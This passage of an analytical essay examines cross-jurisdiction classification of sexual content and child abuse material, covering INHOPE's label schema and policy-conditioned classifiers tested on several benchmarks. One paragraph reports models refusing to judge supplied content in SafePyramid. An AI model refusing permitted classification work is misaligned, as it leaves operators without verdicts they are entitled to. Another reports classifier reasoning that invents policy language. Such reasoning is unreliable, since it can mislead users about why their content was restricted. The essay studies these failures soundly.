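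Stored features also make some changes in the law easier to apply. If Germany moved the boundary between its two offences from 14 to 16, software could reclassify every item in the 14–15 band without anyone viewing it again. A new boundary at 15 would split that band, and analysts would have to reassess all the images in it.

### The Universal Classification Schema

INHOPE is trying to extend this approach to its whole network. Its Universal Classification Schema builds on work that Taskforce Argos, a police unit in Queensland, Australia, did between 2017 and 2019. In 2022 INHOPE convened an international working group, which examined laws from around the world and turned their shared characteristics into defined labels. *A universal language for CSAM classification*, published by Safe Online, the project's funder, describes this process. The group also drew on existing schemes, including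 IntelliGrade and the American industry code, according to INHOPE's *Global Standard Project*.

INHOPE launched the first version of the Universal Classification Schema in March 2023 and the second in March 2024. The third followed in June 2025, with refined labels, clearer definitions and more metadata fields, according to *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema*.

One aim was to produce labelled data for training classifiers. Bulgaria processed 72% of the suspected CSAM records that INHOPE's hotlines reported in 2025 through ICCAM, their shared platform. A classifier trained only on "illegal" or "not illegal" verdicts from those records would mostly learn how one country's analysts apply their law. Descriptive labels, which record observable features, would depend less on that law, although one team's habits in judging age could still dominate.

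Under the original plan in INHOPE's *The Global Standard project*, hotlines would use the labels for about a year, and their work would produce an annotated set of hashes and the basis for a "Translation Matrix" between classification schemes. INHOPE's *The future of the Universal Classification Schema* added dates to the plan in March 2024. The table compares that plan with what INHOPE has since announced.

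| Step | Planned date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schema labels in ICCAM | Mid-2024 | Available since the new version of ICCAM, announced in April 2026, but optional |
| Annotated dataset | End of 2024 | Not mentioned in INHOPE's spring 2026 updates |
| Automated legal assessment in every INHOPE country | After the dataset | Not mentioned in those updates |

Safe Online says analysts can already use automated assessment, which is hard to reconcile with INHOPE's plan, where it comes after the dataset. In its review of 2025, eco still describes automated assessment as a possibility, and says someone must first "translate" the labels into each country's legal categories. An eco employee sits on the council that maintains the Schema, so the hotline is well placed to know.

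The dataset was supposed to represent "any possible combination" of labels, which is probably impossible. INHOPE doesn't publish the labels, but a scheme with 20 yes-or-no labels would have more than a million combinations, many of which would never occur in a real image. Lawyers don't need an example of each combination to map the labels to a law, because they can write a rule as a set of conditions, such as "photograph, and under 18, and sexual activity", and then test it on the combinations near its boundaries.

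Adoption has been modest so far. At INHOPE's conference in October 2025, its project manager reported 500 requests for access, 65 trained professionals and more than 30 users (INHOPE, 2025). The training figure is puzzling, because the *Annual Report 2024* records over 150 participants in that year's sessions. It may include only people who completed a course. Woolfe (2026), in *Opening from the Executive Director*, lists faster adoption among the year's aims.

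The new version of ICCAM may even give hotlines a reason to keep their old categories. They can set up shortcuts based on their national classification systems, while annotation with the Schema is "available but not mandatory" (INHOPE, 2026). The hotlines exchanged almost 4.8 million records in 2025. An analyst with a long queue will be tempted to record only what national law requires, even if a fuller description would save colleagues elsewhere from viewing the image.

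Outsiders can't easily check how well the Schema works. INHOPE's *Terms of Use Universal Classification Schema* makes the labels confidential, although research institutions and technology companies can apply for access. Users may adopt part of the Schema but may not alter it, because labels are comparable only if everyone means the same thing by them.

Safe Online quotes INHOPE's project manager as saying that the Schema can map to any legal criteria for this material worldwide, but the terms are more cautious. INHOPE supplies the Schema "as-is", makes each user responsible for complying with the law, and caps its own liability at €1,000. A platform that relied on a faulty mapping would therefore be responsible for the result.

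### Where feature labels fall short

Some "observable features", such as apparent age, are themselves judgements. BSR, an organisation that advises companies on human rights, calls age determination one of the biggest challenges in this field. It also says that some companies' models are less accurate for children of colour and more likely to classify them as older than they are. This is one possible cause of the racial gap in OpenAI's classifier.

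Clearer instructions can make such judgements more consistent. Google worked with Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health to revise its guidelines on assessing puberty, and planned to share them with other organisations by the end of 2025. But analysts who follow the guidelines closely could still all be wrong about whether the same person is under 18.

When hotlines share descriptions of an image, they also share any mistakes in them. Suppose each hotline's analyst has a 10% chance of recording a particular 17-year-old as an adult. If three hotlines assess the image independently, the chance that all three make this mistake is 0.1%. If two of them reuse the first hotline's description, it is 10%. In practice their errors wouldn't be fully independent, but a second assessment is still worthwhile when a person looks close to 18. For an obviously young child, it would expose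 another analyst to the image for little benefit.

Other facts are missing from the file. Some countries exempt pictures that teenagers make of themselves and share consensually, and others consider why someone produced an image. In these cases the mapping should return "depends" and name the missing fact, because a yes or no would hide the uncertainty.

Some countries may have no definition to map. ICMEC's figures imply that at least 44 countries lacked a specific definition of CSAM in 2023 (the 34 with partial legislation plus the 10 with none). Local lawyers could still infer a rule from obscenity law or court decisions, but a platform should be able to distinguish their interpretation from a rule copied out of a statute.

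Laws also change faster than a large mapping is likely to be updated. The number of countries with sufficient laws rose from 118 to 138 between ICMEC's December 2018 and November 2023 editions, and that count would leave out many smaller amendments. The pending revision of the EU Directive alone would require lawyers to recheck the mappings for EU member states.

INHOPE's *Universal Classification Schema Expert Council* asks council members to keep the Schema's labels in line with changing legislation and requires them to meet at least once a year. That schedule may be enough for the labels, but the legal rules need someone in each country who can update them when a law takes effect. Each result should also carry the date and the versions of the labels and legal rule used. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether two different results reflect a change in the law or a mistake.

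A new label creates a backlog of old images to review. If a country begins to treat identifiable and non-identifiable people differently, and no existing field records whether someone is identifiable, software can't work that out from the old descriptions. Analysts would have to look at the images again, and the Schema was meant to reduce such repeated exposure.

### Attempts at a scheme for adult content

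No public scheme seems to do for adult sexual content what IntelliGrade does for child abuse images, though people have tried parts of the idea. The Internet Content Rating Association, founded in 1999, asked websites to describe their own content with standard labels, including some for nudity and sexual material. Parents could then set filters to block content based on those labels. This kept the descriptions separate from the blocking rules, but the rules reflected families' preferences, not countries' laws. The association's successor ended the scheme in 2010.

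Phil Archer, who worked there from 2000 to 2008, later considered how different rating systems could exchange information. In *Interoperable Content Classification*, he argues that the best schemes develop in response to their own audience's needs. A related document, *A Classification Vocabulary*, warns against treating descriptors as universal properties. Many systems have a descriptor for gambling, for example, but others could reasonably ignore gambling.

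That objection is stronger for adult content than for child abuse material, because countries' laws on adult content have less in common. A vocabulary built from American law would include uncovered body parts but probably have no field for the absence of religious clothing, which can make an image intimate under Australian law. The designers would have to survey many laws before choosing the fields, as INHOPE's working group did, and add fields when another country joined.

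The more recent *Shared Vocabulary Labels* comes from IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports moderators of independent social networks. The vocabulary gives them common labels and definitions for many kinds of harm, translated into languages including French, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. This can help two platforms mean the same thing by a label. But its stated purpose is clear and consistent moderation, and a platform would still have to work out what each label implies under local law.

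StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, is the closest equivalent to the Baseline for intimate image abuse. An adult can create a hash of an intimate image on their own device and send only the hash, which participating companies use to look for copies. The list works across borders because it records an objection from the person shown. Companies still apply their own policies when they find a match.

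A feature scheme could include a consent field with three values: "confirmed", "refused" and "unknown". In the earlier example of 1,000 nude photographs, other people had posted 50 without permission. If 20 of the 50 people shown in those had objected, and nobody had supplied proof of consent, 20 images would be marked "refused" and 980 "unknown". The 980 would consist of 950 lawful posts and 30 abusive ones, and no legal mapping could separate them.

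## Classifiers that are given the local rule when they run

IntelliGrade and the Universal Classification Schema let software apply a country's law to features that an analyst has already recorded, but most posts and chatbot answers have no such record. A policy-conditioned classifier doesn't need one, because it receives the written rule with the content and classifies the content by that rule. An operator can run the same model in Canada and Spain and change only the text of the rule.

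### From written rule to verdict

OpenAI released two open-weight classifiers of this kind in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each takes a policy and some text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. An ordinary classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

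Suppose a user posts a sexual story about a fictional 16-year-old. If the policy uses Canada's definition of child pornography, the model must decide whether the character is under 18, and then whether the story advocates an offence or consists mainly of describing one for a sexual purpose. If the policy uses Spain's definition, the model only has to recognize that the item is text, because that definition requires a visual representation.

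A classifier can also be given a company's own rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Shieldstral, the guard model that answers a yes/no question, works more simply. Its input has three parts: a general instruction that sets how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image. The model computes a number for the answer "yes" and another for "no", *z*₁ and *z*₀, and converts them into a score:

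*s* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₀)).

By default, Shieldstral flags the item if *s* is at least 0.5. It has 3 billion parameters and produces only one word, so it needs much less computation than a model that reasons at length. But it gives no explanation, and its developers trained it on short questions, whereas a statute's conditions may fill a page.

### Removing the error floor

The error floor calculated earlier exists because a fixed classifier gives the same answer everywhere for an item that some jurisdictions forbid and others allow. A policy-conditioned classifier computes *g*(*x*, *R*ⱼ), where *R*ⱼ is the written rule of jurisdiction *j*, so its answer can change with the rule. If each rule determines a label for every item and the model applies the rules perfectly, *g*(*x*, *R*ⱼ) always equals the correct label *y*ⱼ(*x*) and the floor is zero. In the example with 1,000 items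 and three jurisdictions, expected errors would fall from 105 to zero.

A model that misapplies its rule on more than 10.5% of those items would do worse than the best single rule applied perfectly. Fixed classifiers also misapply their rules, so the practical threshold is somewhat higher. Still, OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A service that operates in one country and has that many labels may be better off with a fixed classifier.

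Cost is another obstacle. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. To save money, in some areas the company uses small, fast classifiers to select which content the reasoning model examines. That can bring back the original problem, because the small classifier has a fixed definition. If it only detects nudity, it won't send the portrait of a Muslim woman without her niqab to the larger model, so giving that model Australia's definition of an intimate image won't help.

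### Written instructions or example decisions

An operator can also convey a rule by showing the model earlier decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared the two methods on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. The set was divided equally among random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements.

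For the written method, the researchers supplied Bluesky's label descriptions (242 words), then added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules for applying the labels, or both. For the example method, they supplied ten moderated posts per label and ten safe posts. The table shows F1 on the random posts, using either the full written policy or examples chosen as typical of each label.

| Model | Written policy | Example decisions |
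|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so a difference of 0.01 isn't meaningful. The methods differ more clearly in speed and price. Adding examples to the prompt made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and Gemini 3.5 about 2.7 times as expensive. For child abuse images, which a company generally can't lawfully collect and put in a prompt, the written rule is the only option.

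The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human judges did. A statute is often closer to a label description than to a set of detailed rules, so giving a model only the text of a law is likely to cause over-blocking.

Shieldstral did badly with Bluesky's policy. It caught 96% of the harmful posts in the random sample but flagged 34% of all posts in the sample, for an F1 of 0.13. Yet *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 0.913 in its developers' test of adaptability, close to the 0.941 of the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. That test pairs a text that fits the question with a harmful text from a neighbouring category, such as violence and kidnapping. It measures whether the model can tell harms apart, while a random sample of posts mostly measures whether it leaves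 harmless ones alone. The test also changes the text while keeping the question fixed, whereas applying different national laws means judging the same text under different rules.

### When training overrides the rule

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, had over 20 general-purpose models judge 2,000 English texts under four sets of rules, for comments on a news livestream, chat during an esports match, shopping reviews and a programming forum. The shopping site banned all insults, for example, but the esports chat banned only insults about gender. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed.

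GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the rule permits them, which is plausible, but precision also falls when a rule forbids fewer texts. General insults appear in 591 of the texts and gendered insults in 176. A classifier that caught 80% of forbidden texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would have a precision of 0.77 if 591 texts were forbidden and 0.44 if 176 were, with no change in how it reacts to offensive words.

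More reasoning raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 on changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65, but made the model about seven times slower across the benchmark. It lowered GLM-4.5's average F1 on changing rules from 0.57 to 0.55. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised F1 by an average of 0.03 across six models.

A separate set of 1,400 texts tested overlapping violations. Of the 980 harmful texts, 81% broke more than one rule. A sexual post about a child that also shares someone's private image needs both labels, since different laws and reporting duties may apply to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when every label counted equally but 0.54 when every category counted equally, because it did worse on the rarer categories. Language models supplied most of the benchmark's labels and people settled the hardest cases, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between models.

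A more direct test keeps the content and changes the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images and 28 policies, covering nudity and cultural taboos among other subjects. A policy for medical education might allow a nude image that a family service forbids. Models get credit on the main score only if they handle such reversals correctly. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, and a small model that the researchers had trained on pairs of opposing policies scored 72.1. The trained model's F1 still dropped from 86.8 on familiar types of policy to 67.0 on new ones.

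Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a supplied rule and deleted only that rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to follow supplied policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, and 82% for Qwen3-4B when it reasoned first. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by about seven points. An operator could run the same check before entering a new country by deleting the local rule and seeing whether the verdicts that depended on it change.

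Models sometimes refuse to judge content even when given a policy. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the cases in *SafePyramid*, which tests how well models apply supplied policies in ten areas, including sexual content. Refusing may protect someone in a chatbot conversation, but it leaves a post without a verdict when the model is used as a classifier.

### Rules with exceptions

Sexual-content laws have many exceptions, such as Denmark's for teenagers who share their own pictures with a partner. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well models handle exceptions in *SafePyramid*. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations, first with independent rules, then with exceptions and conditions, and finally with invented concepts that a model couldn't have seen in training. The table shows how often a model named exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

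| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This standard is strict because each conversation broke about six rules, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. A service that only has to decide whether to block a post would do better than these figures suggest. Still, the jump from 2.0% to 42.3% shows that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply many rules with exceptions if someone first gathers the clauses relevant to each rule. When policies contained exceptions, these caused more errors than any other type of rule for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, and to miss other facts that ruled it out.

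*AdaGuard* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a model trained on supplied policies. The model's 8-billion-parameter version listed the complete set of broken rules in 77.1% of 1,000 examples, and did as well with policies of 51 to 100 rules. But half of those examples broke no rule, so the right answer for them was an empty list.

### Can models keep legal systems apart?

A model may know several countries' laws from its training and confuse the supplied one with another. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CROSSLEX* with 6,149 questions about the law of China, California and Germany, in areas including criminal and family law. Each set of facts leaves out the country. If a 16-year-old buys an online membership, for example, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China, the minor may be able to cancel it in California, and it may need a legal representative's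 consent in Germany.

The models had three tasks: answer under one named law, choose the option with the right answers for all three places, and match each place with its conclusion from a list.

| Model | One named law | Choose the combination | Match every conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

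The first column is the most relevant to a classifier that receives one country's rule. Its results are reassuring, but they overstate what the models can do because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other models had agreed about the answer and the legal source. Citations were much less accurate than answers. GPT-5.6 got nearly every answer right under a named law but scored only 60.0 out of 100 for citing the correct provisions.

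The low scores in the last column should be read with caution. GPT-5.6 matched each country correctly about half the time. It matched all three in 43.7% of cases, but would have done so in only about 11% if its mistakes about the three countries had been independent. It must therefore have tended to get all three right or all three wrong. It may have swapped the laws, but a problem with the format of its answers could produce the same pattern. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models that had to agree on the questions, so it would be surprising if its successor truly failed 56% of the time.

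An operator can avoid most of this risk by giving the model one law at a time. The questions also asked for legal conclusions about invented facts. Nobody has published a similar test in which models judge the same sexual posts under several countries' laws.

### Finding the law that applies

A service can't give its classifier the right local rule if it doesn't know where the user is. Yahoo faced this problem in 2000, when a Paris court ordered it to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Court-appointed experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked them to declare their nationality. Location data have improved, but a virtual private network can still make a user in Germany appear to be in the Netherlands.

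Imperfect location data are much better than none. In the example with 1,000 items, suppose the service picks the wrong jurisdiction for 10% of users, spread evenly over the other two jurisdictions. A classifier that applies each rule perfectly would then make about 20 errors. With 30% of users misplaced, it would make about 61, still fewer than the 105 errors from applying the best single rule to everyone.

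If the service is unsure which jurisdiction a user is in, it can replace traffic shares with probabilities for that user. If there is a 70% chance that the user is in jurisdiction A, the only one that forbids an item, flagging the item is better when missing it would be more than 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 times as bad as wrongly blocking it. A chatbot can also ask the user, which is better than assuming a country from the language of the question.

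Even with perfect location data, a platform must still work out whose location counts. New York's chatbot law depends on where the user is. Australia's ban on sharing intimate images applies if either the poster or the person shown ordinarily lives in Australia. A man in Toronto can therefore break it by posting an intimate picture of a woman who lives in Sydney, and the platform may not know where she lives.

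If someone in Paris posts that picture and people in Tokyo see it, French, Japanese and Australian rules could all matter. The operator can run the classifier once for each law, but may need to act differently on each result. Japan's obscenity rule restricts what people in Japan distribute and see, so hiding the picture there may be enough. Australia's rule protects the woman, who suffers wherever people see the picture, so there is a good case for removing it everywhere.

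Courts sometimes extend one country's rule beyond its borders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), a defamation case, the EU's highest court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering a platform to remove unlawful content worldwide. If many courts made such orders for disputed sexual content, platforms would move towards the union rule, removing everywhere what any one country prohibits, even if their classifiers could apply each country's rule separately.

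Errors also add up as a classifier applies more laws. If it wrongly flagged 1% of lawful posts under each of 27 national rules, and the mistakes were independent, 24% of posts that were lawful everywhere would get at least one false flag. The operator should therefore act on a flag only where that rule applies.

Putting all the rules into one prompt does not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt contained several policies and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model's accuracy was 46.3%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors were independent, accuracy of about 93% on each would produce the same result.

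### Statutes that are too vague to supply

Hungary's new child-protection law restricts anything that could seriously damage a minor's moral development. A classifier given only that sentence has no definition of such damage and will probably rely on its training instead. A US obscenity rule has the same weakness, because "community standards" means little unless the operator describes the community.

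Even a detailed written policy leaves room for interpretation. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 received the same policy, but Qwen3.5 often chose "porn" for posts that Gemma 4 labelled "sexual" or "figurative". The two models cited different passages in support. Human reviewers preferred Gemma 4's choice in 89% of the disputes between "sexual" and "porn", but across all types of dispute the reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

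Lawyers can turn a statute into a working rule with definitions, exceptions and decided cases, much as Cisco did with its long definitions. An online guide, *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and sending ambiguous cases to a person, especially where regions differ. It also puts the best length for a policy at 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words), which is too short for many statutes and their exceptions, so an operator may have to split the law into several questions.

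The working rule is an interpretation of Hungarian law, and the operator should label it as one. If the courts later read the law more narrowly, every classifier verdict based on the rule may need review. Even a precise rule can't supply facts that the file lacks, such as whether there was consent.

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. A hosting service in the EU must give reasons when it restricts content, and if it copies them from the classifier, it could give the user a persuasive explanation based on a rule that doesn't exist.

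### Whether to enforce every local rule

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu defended national control of the internet in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They argued that people in different countries want different rules, so more people can live under rules they favour if each country sets its own. This argument is strong for sexual content. French legislators debated consent at length before they changed the definition of sexual assault, and a company that applies an American definition in France overrides their decision. A single worldwide rule is also usually the local rule of the company's home country.

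Goldsmith and Wu recognised that the same power lets governments censor. Rebecca MacKinnon's *Consent of the Networked* (2012) gave that danger more weight, describing how Chinese internet companies police their own users on the state's behalf. A policy-conditioned classifier makes such policing easier. Enforcing Russia's ban on "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" once required thousands of labelled examples or a large staff, but an operator can now write the ban in a paragraph for the classifier to apply. OpenAI can't easily prevent this, because anyone may download gpt-oss-safeguard and modify it.

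The classifier could also enforce the law more thoroughly than any government does now. Bluesky's national labelling services, for example, act only on reported posts. A model that checked every post against the same laws could find many more violations. A restrictive law's effect depends largely on how rarely it is enforced, and legislators may never have considered the effects of full enforcement.

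In a 2018 report to the Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that companies base their content rules on human-rights law instead of the varying laws of states or their own interests. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must have a basis in law, serve one of a few listed aims and be necessary for that aim. Protecting public morals is one of those aims, so the standard does not rule out local rules on sexual content.

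Two human rights decisions suggest where to limit the local rules a classifier is given. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's seizure of a book for schoolchildren that had a chapter on sex, although it circulated freely in many other European countries. The court found no uniform European idea of morals and left national authorities some discretion. In *Fedotova v Russian Federation* (2012), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Russia had violated the rights of a woman fined under a regional ban on "propaganda of homosexuality", because the state had not justified treating homosexuality differently from heterosexuality. A company that followed these decisions could give its classifier a rule that restricts sexually explicit material for minors, but not one that restricts people's stories because those people are gay.

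In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), the legal scholar evelyn douek argues that human-rights standards are often too vague to decide particular cases, and that companies could cite them to make their own preferences look legitimate. That criticism is convincing for borderline nudity, where the requirement that a restriction be "necessary" could support several answers. It is weaker for a rule that singles out a group, because the ban on discrimination is much clearer.

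Human-rights law is therefore more useful for deciding which rules a classifier may receive than for judging each post. A company could review a local rule before using it, publish the wording and apply it only in that country. The company would still face a hard choice if it rejected a rule. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should obey local law and, where it conflicts with human rights, look for ways to honour those rights. The principles don't cover what a company should do when it can honour them only by breaking the law or leaving the country.
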